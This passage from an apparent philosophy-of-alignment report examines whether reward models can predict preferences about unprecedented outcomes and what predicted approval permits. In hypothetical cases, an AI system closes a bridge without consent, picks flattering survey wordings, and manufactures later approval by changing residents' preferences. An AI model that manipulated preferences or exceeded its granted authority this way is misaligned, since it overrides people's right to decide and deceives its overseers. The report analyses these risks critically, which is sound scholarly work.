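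A team planning a computer aid for resuscitation decisions described a similar difficulty on a BMJ blog. The program could predict the instruction in a patient's file, the instruction the patient would have wanted, or the one the patient and a doctor would have agreed on after discussion. It could also predict whether doctors would try to resuscitate the patient. These predictions may all differ for the same person. Hospital records contain examples of filed instructions and of doctors' actions, so these are the easiest to train on, but substituted judgement requires predicting what the patient would have wanted.

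### Advising, breaking ties and deciding

The designers of these systems gave the predictions very different amounts of power.

| System | Source of the preferences | Role of the prediction | Status when described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food donations (Lee and colleagues) | 23 people involved with the charity | Advises a dispatcher | Tested on past donations, with use in the field planned |
| Driverless cars (Noothigattu and colleagues) | 1.3 million website visitors | Decides, if technical and legal options run out | Proof of concept |
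| Kidney exchange (Freedman and colleagues) | 289 online workers | Breaks ties | Simulation |
| Patient preference predictor (Rid and Wendler) | Survey respondents | Advises the family and doctors | Proposal, with one early version tested on survey data |
| Personalised predictor (Earp and colleagues) | The patient's own records | Advises the family and doctors | Proposal |

None of these publications describes a system in everyday use, but Shalowitz and colleagues considered giving a predictor more power. It could replace surrogates altogether, or people could choose it in advance, in the document where they would otherwise name a surrogate. The second option differs from the rest of the table because the patient would have agreed to rely on the prediction.

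A system designed to advise people may end up making their decisions. 412 Food Rescue's dispatchers would see the twelve highest-ranked recipients and could pick any of them, and almost all the participants were glad that a person would make the final choice. One staff member mentioned that a dispatcher might know which organisation loves peaches and bakes pies with them. But a dispatcher with 100 donations to place might simply accept the first suggestion every time, so that the models' ranking would determine every recipient. Only a field trial would show how often that happens.

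Case reports like these can show that a system is feasible and that the people who helped build it like it. Lee and colleagues found that participants trusted the algorithm and thought it fair, but these were volunteers who had spent hours with the researchers. One donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. People who had only received the algorithm's decisions might feel differently.

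The reports also can't show that the predictions were right about new cases, since that would require asking the people concerned. The charity could do this for a sample of donations by having participants rank the real candidates before seeing how their models had ranked them. For patients, Earp and colleagues suggest comparing predictions with what people said shortly before they lost the ability to decide and, where possible, after they recovered. If a patient's answers from before and after the illness differed, the researchers would have to decide which set the predictor should have matched.

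## Philosophical arguments: whether there is a preference to predict

Designers of patient preference predictors assume that an unconscious patient has a preference, even if nobody can find out what it is. This assumption is reasonable for antibiotics for pneumonia, but much more doubtful for outcomes unlike anything people have lived through. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a reward model's score for such an outcome could be right or wrong.

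### When the measures come apart

Stuart Armstrong, whose theorem with Mindermann showed that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what people want, has also argued that extreme situations can leave human values undefined. An engineer can measure what somebody wants by asking them, watching what they choose, or seeing what they later regret. In ordinary life these measures roughly agree, since people tend to avoid what they say they dislike and to regret it when they don't.

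Armstrong compares them to weather instruments in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. Temperature, air pressure, wind speed and cloud cover always change together there, so residents can tell what kind of day it is from any one of them. On the first day of warm rain, some readings match a sunny day and others match a snowstorm.

One of Armstrong's examples is whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would copy a person's mind into a computer. Perfect copies would end death and perhaps most suffering. But if the copies were imperfect, a person's character might change radically, or somebody might subtly manipulate it. Or people might lose their memories over the course of a year and have only stored pictures and videos to consult.

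The measures could disagree. Suppose 80% of people say in a survey that they would refuse to become such a copy, 70% of people who are actually dying accept, and 95% of the resulting copies say they are glad. A reward model fitted to the survey would score copying 1.4 below refusal. One fitted to the choices of the dying would score it 0.8 above refusal, and one fitted to the copies' answers would score it 2.9 above.

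Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask which measure to follow when the measures disagree. People trusted each measure because it agreed with the others, and choosing between them now would require a theory of what human values are. Armstrong calls such situations morally underdefined, because existing human values don't determine what is good.

The measures also fail in everyday life, as Armstrong acknowledges. In 1919 several of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose baseball games, so anyone who assumed they wanted to win would have misjudged their aims. People are usually good at spotting such cases, but nobody has managed to write down how they do it or had any practice spotting them in emulations.

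Armstrong also draws an analogy with the law. When southern states began to leave the Union in the winter of 1860–61, the US Constitution seemed to rule out secession, but it was unclear whether the president could use force to prevent it, because the question had never come up. President Buchanan held that secession was illegal but that the federal government couldn't stop it. His successor, Abraham Lincoln, claimed war powers to stop it. The two presidents extended precedent in different directions.

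A lawyer who knew every American statute and judgment in 1859 might have been able to predict what Lincoln would do. On Armstrong's reading, the lawyer couldn't have predicted what the law required, because the law hadn't settled it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, however, held that even hard cases usually have a right answer, which follows from the principles that best justify the law as a whole. Philosophers have had a similar argument about what is good for a person.

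### What people would want on reflection

On one view, a reward model should predict what people would want if they knew more and thought harder. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how philosophers arrived at theories of this kind. The simplest theory is that something is good for me if I desire it. But I may desire a drug without knowing its long-term effects, so philosophers turned to what I would desire if I were informed. My informed self must also be able to understand the information and have had the experiences that some of it requires. Someone who meets all these conditions is very different from me. An uneducated labourer's fully informed self, for example, may enjoy proving theorems, but that doesn't make theorems good for the labourer.

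In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton suggested treating the informed self as an adviser. On his view, something is good for me if my informed self would want me to want it in my actual situation. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* uses a trip to the cinema to show how this differs from what the informed self wants for itself. A fully informed person already knows when the film starts, so they have no desire to look it up, but they would advise their ignorant counterpart to do so.

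In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a similar standard for a very powerful AI system. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is, roughly, what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". It includes only the wishes on which people would largely agree under those conditions.

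Yudkowsky expected this extrapolation to be uncertain, and named three quantities to track. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is, and muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when Fred will complain whether or not he gets a banana. All three should weaken a wish to make something happen more than a wish to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the system should consult a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

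On this view, a score for imperfect emulation can be right or wrong before anybody has thought about emulation. But all the choice data come from people as they are, so a developer who trusts the lead of 2.9 needs some reason to believe that better-informed people would agree with the copies. In Fred's case the reason is obvious, because one fact would correct his choice and he would thank anyone who told him. For emulation, nobody knows how large the correction would be or in which direction.

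### Ideal selves that disagree

The philosopher David Sobel calls the whole approach "unworkable" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). One of his objections, as *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* explains, is that people's outlooks change, so each person has many ideal advisers, one for each moment of their life, and these may give conflicting advice. Another is that if some lives can be judged only by living them, the adviser has to live them all, but living one may make it impossible to judge the next without bias. The adviser could live each life with no memory of the others and recover all the memories at the end. However, someone who suddenly remembered thousands of lives might see each one quite differently from the person who had lived it, or might go mad. An adviser who had known perfection might even decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

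Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. Suppose a woman could either cultivate her sympathy for others or become resolutely insensitive to them. A person needs a certain character to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they would have no settled personality with which to prefer one. Rosati also doubts that people must care what such an adviser wants for them, any more than someone who hates chocolate must order it because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would.

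Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't proved that this adviser is impossible, and that the objections apply only to theories requiring full information. A theory could instead be based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. This is a good reply when the unknown facts are ordinary, such as the side effects of a drug. It helps less with emulation, because she may be unable to know what it is like to be an imperfect copy.

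*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests that an AI system could instead simulate many versions of a person, developed from different starting times along different paths, and let them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. No version would have to live more than one life, so none would need amnesia. The article concedes that the members might still think the ordinary person better off dead. It also stresses that some vagueness is tolerable because the parliament is meant to help an AI system estimate what is good for someone and doesn't have to define it. But somebody must choose the members and the voting rule, and those choices can determine the result. With three voters in the driverless-car example, averaging and majority voting gave opposite verdicts.

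The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who used to find this family of views the most plausible account of value, asks who chooses the method of idealisation. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel, but would say afterwards that it had opened their eyes. More facts won't settle whether the altruist's ideal self should have read it, because the altruist and the egoist they would become can agree on every fact.

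People may be torn about how they should be idealised, and if they choose the method themselves they can make mistakes, for example by picking one that would lock in their present errors. Asking which method they would choose after being idealised is circular, and the test is too easy to pass, since a thoroughly brainwashed person may well approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith also suspects that the order in which someone reads books and has experiences could permanently affect the values they end up with.

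Carlsmith accepts that a person's possible ideal selves may still agree on a lot. None of the remotely plausible ones would devote their resources to torturing cats, so a very low score for that doesn't depend on which one is authoritative. They may disagree about emulation. Suppose there are ten equally defensible ways to idealise people, and six favour copying by 2.9 while four oppose it by the same amount. Pooling them predicts that 59% of choices would favour copying, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.4. A model that outputs 2.9 in effect uses one of the six, and the developer may never have noticed that there was a choice.

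### Choices as evidence of value

Other philosophers think that what is good doesn't depend on what anybody wants, however well informed they are. Shemmer describes James Griffin's view that it is reasonable to desire only what is worth desiring. Choice data would then be evidence of value, roughly as witness statements are evidence of a crime.

David Enoch argued in 2005 that idealising desires makes more sense if there is an independent truth for them to track. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate over Sobel's paper, quotes the argument. People make sure a watch has a good battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, they would have no such reason to care about the battery. Enoch likewise asks why anyone would improve the conditions under which people form desires if the desires had no such truth to track.

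Those who base value on desire have a partial answer. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would make her unhappy. She wants a happy marriage, so knowing this would help her get what she already wants. But as Carlsmith points out, this justifies correcting only mistakes about how to reach one's goals. Most theories of idealisation are also meant to settle conflicts between goals, and the facts don't show which goal should take priority.

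If value is independent of desire, a confident score is justified only where people are reliable judges. Agreement among them isn't enough, because they may all be making the same mistake. Suppose that copying kills the original person, and that this is very bad even if everyone involved is pleased with the result. Then 95% approval from the copies would be sincere but misleading. We have no independent way to check people's judgments of value. Shemmer remarks that the history of philosophy is full of failed attempts to find an independent notion of the good, which is largely why so many philosophers turned to desires.

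Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has argued that human judgement may fail in situations far from those that formed it, much as a trained model can fail on unfamiliar inputs. People developed their moral responses among other people with ordinary powers and lifespans. They have never edited their own memories or had to resist arguments that a superhuman system designed to persuade them. If Dai is right, asking people about an unprecedented outcome after it happens could still produce bad data.

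Dai's point also counts against relying on ideal reflection, because a fully informed person would be further from ordinary human life than anybody has ever been. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who recommends filling the world with intricate patterns of light but can't explain why to the original Carlsmith, who would be happy with a world of puppies. It is hard to say whether the enlarged self has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

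### Extensions that people make

There may also be no fact about such cases until people settle them. Armstrong took this view in *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, saying that there isn't a "true essence of human value out there" for an AI system to find. In Armstrong's view, people have partial and conflicting preferences about the situations they know or have imagined, and an AI system has to build a reasonable extension of these preferences to new situations.

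Armstrong uses the term concept extrapolation for the general task of extending a concept whose meaning has become unclear because features that always occurred together no longer do. When people's goals depend on the concept, Armstrong calls the task value extrapolation. There may be only one sensible extension, as with a car painted a new colour, which is still a car, or there may be several. For example, the old idea of temperature split into the quantity that physicists measure and the feeling of being hot or cold.

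Even if people make an extension, they can make it well or badly. Armstrong's favourite success is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The result went against the writers' intentions, but a fairly straight historical line connects it to their declaration. Legal equality is another example. People's feelings about fairness depend so much on the situation that a storyteller can turn them in almost any direction. Societies built a fairly simple, workable principle from those feelings, but Armstrong thinks that people starting again from the same feelings might well have built a different one.

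In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Armstrong tests readers' ability to extend their values to new cases. He imagines an AI system that runs a company and uses cloned human brain tissue to make partly sentient teddy bears as companions for its shareholders. Readers may think first of pets, of servants or of the misuse of human tissue, and their verdicts may depend on which comparison occurs to them. This is roughly what one would expect from the experiments on constructed preferences. Armstrong claims that people's verdicts vary but are rarely disastrous, and that an AI system needs to learn the same skill. The first claim is hard to test because somebody has to judge which verdicts are disastrous. Armstrong admits that what counts as extending a value well is itself a value judgement, which also has to be extended to new cases.

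An AI system could hedge between several reasonable extensions. Armstrong says that the worth of the Mona Lisa in human lives is undefined for anyone who hasn't worked it out, but that most of the answers people might reach would leave a world with both art and people in it. One rough method is to add the logarithms of the scores that each extension gives an outcome. The logarithm falls without limit as a score approaches zero, so the system would never give up all the art for a few more lives, or all the people for a little more art.

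Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that this can't work if one extension rewards exactly what another penalizes. Armstrong called the method a placeholder and agreed that it struggles with directly opposed values. Emulation may be such a case. Copying saves a life if an imperfect copy counts as the same person, but otherwise the original dies and a stranger takes their place. Making more copies would therefore improve the world on one extension and make it worse on the other.

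On this view, the lead of 2.9 could be a forecast of what people will decide, which someone could check afterwards, or a proposal for them to consider, but it can't be a report of what they already want. If an AI system acts on the forecast before people decide, it may help make the forecast come true, for example if millions of copies already exist by the time people vote. It is a separate question whether anyone has given the system the right to settle the matter.

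### Outcomes that change the person who judges

Even someone with firm values may be unable to apply them to certain outcomes. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it. The OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives Paul's example of the durian, a fruit that people tend to love or despise. People who have only heard that it smells like dead rats can't know how they will feel about the taste. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences, as having a child may do.

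Paul argues that such experiences are a problem for the standard theory of rational choice. *Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul, 2019) describes the problem as a gap in the calculation where a person would normally put the value of what the experience is like.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew and several others reply that the theory already deals with uncertainty and can treat this as another case. Suppose I think there is a 50% chance that durian is worth 10 to me and a 50% chance that it is worth −8. Its expected value is 1, so I should choose a pineapple worth 2 instead. If the chance that durian is worth 10 is 60%, its expected value is 2.8 and I should try it. *Expecting the Unexpected* adds that new experiences usually resemble old ones in some respects, and that this partial knowledge can often supply the probabilities. The brain scans of people imagining tea jelly fit this suggestion.

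Paul answers that a person who chooses a whole way of life from such estimates isn't choosing authentically, because they rely on other people's reports rather than their own grasp of what that life would be like. Critics of patient preference predictors make a similar complaint. This objection is a reason to dislike deciding this way, but someone who has to decide may have nothing better to go on.

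Pettigrew's reply also implies that one number is a poor summary of an unprecedented outcome. A reward model that gives durian a score of 1 ranks it just below pineapple, where it would also rank a slightly dull fruit that nobody feels strongly about. To be useful to a cautious planner, the model would also have to output the 10 and the −8.

Uncertainty about a value is easier to handle than a change in the standard for judging it. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, the philosopher Krister Bykvist considers people who would prefer the life they didn't choose, whichever one they chose. If their preferences determine what is good for them, and those preferences depend on the choice, they have no stable standard for choosing. Emulation could produce the opposite pattern, in which people oppose copying until it happens and favour it from then on.

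Pettigrew has suggested taking a weighted average of the values of a person's earlier and later selves. In the emulation example, copying scored −1.4 in the survey and +2.9 among the copies. With equal weights the average is about +0.75, but it becomes negative if the earlier selves get more than about two-thirds of the weight. This calculation assumes that the two numbers measure strength of preference on the same scale, which the choice data can't establish.

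The islanders could face a milder version of this. Before their bridge closes, they may dread losing it. Ten years later, those who stayed may love the quiet, and those who hated it may have moved to the mainland, where nobody surveys them. A reward model trained on answers from before the closure would give the closure a low score, and one trained on the remaining residents' answers would give it a high one.

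## Philosophical arguments: what a predicted preference permits

Suppose an AI system runs the island town's transport, and its reward model predicts that 80% of residents would approve of permanently closing the bridge to cars and running a free ferry instead. Nobody has proposed this or asked the residents about it. Even if the prediction is correct, it doesn't follow that the system may close the bridge, because it takes a further argument to get from what people would prefer to what the system is permitted to do.

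In small matters, people often act without first getting consent. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) describes a passenger asleep on a train at the last stop. It seems fine to wake them with a gentle touch, since they would surely agree to it. But Enoch also describes a colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked, but would resent anyone who took it without asking. Even if a model correctly predicted that the colleague would say yes, a system that took the book on that basis would still cause resentment.

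### Consent that nobody gave

In philosophy, hypothetical consent is consent that a person would have given if asked. It is the natural justification for giving an unconscious patient a blood transfusion, and it underlies patient preference predictors. Political philosophers have used it to support broader claims. John Rawls argued for two principles of justice partly on the grounds that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes.

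In *The Original Position* (1973), Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". An actual agreement is a reason to hold people to its terms, even if they misjudged their own interests, but an agreement they would have made is not. Suppose some poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short, and the player who is about to win refuses to throw the hand in. The others can say that this player would have agreed before the game to throw in any such hand. In Dworkin's view, that only draws attention to how fair the rule is, and the reason to follow it is its fairness.

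The fact that someone would have agreed to something doesn't always justify holding them to it. If I would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but learn on Tuesday that it is valuable, no court should make me sell it for that price on Wednesday.

Dworkin made an exception for a man whom a doctor finds unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have agreed to a transfusion, his will was already inclined that way when the doctor acted, so he lost nothing by not being asked.

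The islanders differ from this patient. Most people who are bleeding to death already want to live, whereas the islanders have never considered life without a bridge. The 80% figure may only be a forecast of opinions they would form while answering a survey. They are also conscious, so someone could ask them. If quiet streets are a good reason to close the bridge, the town's officials can give the islanders that reason directly. The predicted approval is some evidence that they would find it persuasive.

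### Deep commitments and the last say

Enoch defends hypothetical consent against two objections. One is that whatever would have led the patient to consent, such as wanting to live, already justifies the transfusion, so her hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. Enoch replies that it often doesn't matter why she would have agreed. She might fear death, love her family or want to finish a philosophy paper, and in each case the doctor may go ahead because she would have agreed.

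The other objection is that consent has no effect unless someone actually gives it. Enoch replies that this depends on why consent matters. Suppose two unconscious patients would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake, one because she is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids it, and the other because he is terrified of needles, though he wishes he weren't. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the man who fears needles, but finds it much more troubling to treat the Christian Scientist, because that would violate a commitment at the core of who she is. This is so even if she is happy about the treatment afterwards, so later approval doesn't determine whether the doctor may treat a patient.

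Enoch calls the concern in her case nonalienation, meaning that people should be able to live by the commitments they identify with. Hypothetical consent can address it because a doctor can respect a patient's deep commitments without a conversation.

But consent also protects sovereignty, which is a person's right to have the last say. Enoch imagines a daughter who refuses to pass the salt because she worries about her parent's health. No deep commitment is at stake, but the parent is still entitled to decide, regardless of what they would have decided under other conditions. Enoch thinks sovereignty is especially important in sex and in politics, where a dictatorship would deny people the last say even if it suited everyone's deepest commitments.

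Enoch doesn't discuss reward models, but the distinction implies two limits on what they can justify. First, choice data don't usually show how deep a preference is. The two patients would give the same answer to a question about transfusions, so a model fitted to their answers would give them the same score. Second, closing a public bridge is a political decision, and even a perfectly accurate prediction would not give the system the right to make it.

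### Approval that an action produces

Constructed preferences make it even harder to treat a prediction as permission. Suppose 80% of residents would say yes to "an island free of through traffic", while 35% would say yes to "giving up our only road to the mainland", and both phrases describe the same plan. Whoever chooses which question the model simulates then partly determines the answer.

A system that searches for a favourable question can do this without anyone intending it. Suppose there are twenty fair-sounding wordings, and predicted support for them is normally distributed around 45% with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the most favourable wording would get about 64%. The system could then report a clear majority for a plan that is predicted to lose under most wordings. Enoch argues in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* that even the best cases of nudging, or steering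 people by how one presents their options, are in tension with autonomy. People who are nudged at least get to choose, whereas the residents in a simulated survey never see the question.

By acting first, a system can also create the preferences that lead people to approve of its action later. Suppose 300 of the island's 1,000 residents favour closing the bridge and 700 oppose it, and the system closes it anyway. Over the next ten years, 400 of the opponents move to the mainland, and 200 of the 300 who stay come to love the quiet. A survey then finds that 500 of the remaining 600 residents, or 83%, approve. A forecast of 83% approval would have been correct, but largely because the closure drove out most of the people who objected.

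Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that adjust to what is available. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) discusses them, starting from the premise that consent is both extremely important and often suspicious. Later approval has some weight, since many adults are sincerely glad they were made to go to school. But it can't by itself justify an action that would have produced approval whether or not it was good for people.

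Ordinary training methods may encourage systems to produce such approval. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that standard reward modelling resembles objectives that reward a system for influencing what people want or for locking in their preferences. The paper also suggests that when preferences change, there may be no definitive answer about which action is best.

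### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will shape people's preferences and ask how to govern that influence. They treat asking a question as an intervention. They also cite evidence that choosing something can make a person like it more, mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. Preferences about unprecedented outcomes are likely to be weak and uncertain.

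In their model, a person's preferences and beliefs change at every step along with the rest of the world. The changes depend on what the system does and on how it presents the options. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but only through plans that satisfy five constraints:

- The plan must not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
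- The person must endorse the result at the end.
- The person's preferences must stay within a set distance of where a baseline course of action would have taken them.
- Factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences must not grow.
- The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it must keep their options open.

A resident who came to love the quiet would endorse the closure after ten years, so the second constraint would not rule it out, but the third might. If this resident's chance of favouring closure would have stayed at 30% with the bridge open but rises to 80% with it closed, a strict enough limit would forbid the plan because of the gap of 50 percentage points. Someone still has to choose the limit and the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They note that the right baseline depends on the context. For an AI tutor, it might be a human tutor,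 since a teacher is supposed to change what pupils care about.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong aim. They think each AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that its stakeholders would negotiate and agree on. They accept learning a reward function for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people readily weigh quality against cost. They also argue that developers already train language models on something like role standards, because annotators mostly judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless rather than what would be best for their own lives.

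On this account, a good assistant avoids extrapolating from one context to another without good reason. Suppose someone must choose between staying in a democracy, at high risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The assistant should help them understand the options and remain agnostic about which is better.

This approach gives a fairly clear answer about the bridge. A transport manager's job includes retiming traffic lights but not abolishing the town's only road link, whatever the residents would say about it, so nobody has to predict their preferences.

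The people who set the standards still have to decide whose agreement counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that some groups might have a veto, or that the people most exposed to a harm might get more weight. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) studies how individuals' consent should be combined into a society's consent. One of its principles is that an option should not receive society's consent if only a few voters consent to it, though the number required depends on the application.

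Role standards can also fail to settle new cases, because people write them with familiar ones in mind. A duty to keep traffic safe, for example, may or may not cover sealing off the island in an epidemic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that systems facing questions far from past human experience may need to reason about norms, and that current language models do this unreliably. A standard has a practical advantage over a score because it can include an instruction for cases it doesn't cover, such as "ask the town council".

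### Choices that reasons do not settle

The council might consider everything and still find that neither option is better. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, describes such options as on a par, meaning that they are comparable but not equally good. A common test of whether two options are equal is to improve one slightly. If two careers were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year in one should settle the choice, but for most people it wouldn't.

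A reward model can't represent two options as incomparable, because one score must be higher than, lower than or equal to the other. A system that maximises the score will choose the higher-scoring option whether it leads by 0.01 or by 3. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents that optimise several objectives at once are also structurally unable to identify options that can't be measured on a common scale.

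Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and hand them to people. Chang thinks people can commit to one option rather than toss a coin, because options on a par are not interchangeable. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives Chang's example of choosing a partner. By committing to Harry, you make him the best person to spend your life with, though Tom and Dick were on a par with him before. If that is right, a prediction can't replace a commitment. Even if the system knew that the islanders would commit to a quiet island, the island would not have the value that commitment adds until they did.

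Parity is controversial. Other philosophers explain hard choices by ignorance or by incomparable options, and *Hard Choices* (2017) rejects both explanations. A fitted lead near zero can't show that two options are on a par, because it has several other possible causes. Commitment is also harder to apply to a town than to one person. If 600 residents commit themselves to life without a bridge, it is unclear how that affects the other 400.

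### The case for acting anyway

All these views favour waiting for people to decide, but waiting also has consequences, and people may not have consented to those either. Suppose a storm cracks one of the bridge's piers at midnight. The system can close the bridge or leave it open, and it has no data about either choice in these conditions. The residents are asleep, and if the system refuses to predict what they would want, cars will keep crossing the damaged bridge.

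In one of Enoch's examples, a predicted preference seems to outweigh even an actual refusal. A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and the person who knows it is unsafe doesn't share his language. It may be permissible to hold him back while he struggles, since he would agree if he knew of the danger.

Refusing to extrapolate also favours whatever already exists. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of non-intervention can preserve discrimination, addiction and violence, and that protecting people's agency may then require a system to intervene. They also discuss a strict rule that permits a plan only if it is at least as good as inaction under every version of a person's preferences. Inaction always meets this condition and few other plans may, so a system following the rule would often do nothing.

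Delay can do harm even when people are available to answer. If the island has a 2% chance of a disastrous flood each year, every year of consultation about a flood barrier exposes it to that risk again. Some of the people with the most at stake, such as young children and future residents, can't take part in the consultation. Many good things were also once unprecedented. Planners had to forecast how many people would use BART before anyone could ride it.

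Chang wants people to make the hard choices but thinks it is too late to insist that machines only advise. Algorithms already determine what news people read and who gets a mortgage.

These are strong arguments against a ban on acting on predictions, but they establish much less about how long the permission lasts. The cracked pier justifies closing the bridge at midnight because nobody can consult the residents in time. By morning somebody can, so the system needs a different reason to keep the bridge closed for good. The flood barrier example supports consulting people quickly, or putting up temporary defences while they decide.

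### Five conditions, tried on the bridge

The five conditions below are original to this report as a set, and are based on these authors' positions and on the evidence about how people form preferences. None of these authors combines them or applies them to a case like the bridge. Each condition is tested by whether it would allow the system to close the bridge permanently because it predicts 80% approval.

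Reversibility is the easiest condition to state. According to *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), traditional consent assumes that what people agree to is specific, foreseeable and reversible. Kanwal and Tran's constraint about keeping options open also supports this condition. Demolishing the bridge fails it. A one-year trial of a barrier across the road may fail too, even though a crew could remove the barrier in an hour, because by the end of the year shops may have closed, families may have left, and the residents' preferences may have changed. The test should be whether people could get their old lives back. Passing that test limits the damage from a wrong prediction but does not eliminate it, since the colleague may still resent the loan after the book is returned.

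Enoch's account of sovereignty gives the strongest support for letting residents object, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' emphasis on negotiation also supports it. The system could announce the closure a month ahead and drop the plan if enough people complained. A single complaint couldn't be enough, because almost every plan would then be dropped. If each of 1,000 residents independently had a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody would object is about 1 in 23,000. Somebody has to choose a threshold, which is a political decision. Silence is also ambiguous, because it may come from people who agree, have no opinion or never saw the notice. For a permanent closure, sovereignty seems to require an actual vote.

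The permanent closure fails the condition that predictions agree across framings, since its predicted support is 80% under one wording and 35% under another. Slovic's work on constructed preferences and the "building code" that Payne and colleagues proposed for surveys both support this condition. Closing a cracked bridge overnight would probably pass, since few people want to drive onto a bridge that may collapse, whatever the wording. A model could also pass by ignoring differences in wording that would change real people's answers, so researchers would need to check some of its predictions against those answers.

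Requiring plausible reward functions to agree is a similar safeguard. Armstrong argues that human values can be undefined where the usual measures of them disagree, and Carlsmith points out that a person's possible ideal selves may still agree on a lot. Both points support this safeguard. The permanent closure fails the test because models fitted to residents' views before the closure would disagree with models fitted to their views afterwards. All the plausible models would presumably score the overnight closure favourably. But if a low score from any conceivable reward function ruled out an action, the result would be the same paralysis that Kanwal and Tran describe. Algorithms can build this caution into a system's planning, but people have to decide which functions are plausible enough to include.

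Finally, the stakes matter. The example of the sleeping passenger suggests that a predicted preference may be enough when little is at risk. Kanwal and Tran think requirements should grow with a system's influence, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks. The system may therefore retime a traffic light on a predicted preference alone, since a mistake would delay people by a minute, but it may not remove the bridge on that basis. The estimate of the stakes shouldn't come from the reward model, because the noise experiments suggest that it may be least reliable about the size of a loss. Cruder questions are safer, such as whether anyone could die or lose their home. High stakes don't always favour waiting, as the cracked pier shows.

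Only the chance to object gives the residents any say, so the system could still impose a plan on them that met the other four conditions. The residents could partly solve this by voting in advance to let the system act on its predictions within certain limits. They would then have actually consented, though to a procedure and not to a particular outcome. Their consent would be weakest for outcomes nobody had foreseen, because they couldn't have known what they were agreeing to. But they could reasonably authorise emergency closures of up to two days without having imagined every emergency. The system could then close the cracked bridge at midnight, but it would have to ask the residents before closing it for good.

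## Decision rules for unfamiliar outcomes

The islanders might authorise their transport system to close a cracked bridge at midnight but not to close it permanently. Engineers would then need to turn that permission into a procedure. Always choosing the highest-scoring action is inadequate, because it treats scores for outcomes outside the data like any others. Most alternatives either keep the system away from unfamiliar outcomes or make it ask people about them first.

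### A robot that has never seen lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who programs a robot to travel to a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward function that favours getting there quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so the function has no penalty for it. A robot that optimises this function as written will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

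The researchers suggest treating Alice's function as evidence of what she wants, much like a comparison or a demonstration. It is evidence only about the kind of map she had in mind when she wrote it. They assume that

P(written function, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the average true reward that a robot would earn on the training map by following the written function, and β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get a probability, the robot divides by the total for all the functions she could have written.

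Suppose β is 1 and Alice could have written only two functions, "avoid grass" and "cross grass". If she dislikes grass, a robot on the training map earns 2 by avoiding it and 0 by crossing it, so she writes "avoid grass" with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. If she likes grass, the rewards are reversed and she writes "avoid grass" with probability 12%. A robot that initially considered both preferences equally likely and received "avoid grass" should be 88% sure that she dislikes grass.

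The same calculation doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava. The training map has no lava, so V is the same whether Alice hates it, loves it or doesn't care, and all three possibilities fit her function equally well. Inverse reward design thus leaves the robot with a set of possible reward functions that largely agree about grass and disagree about lava.

### Planning for the worst

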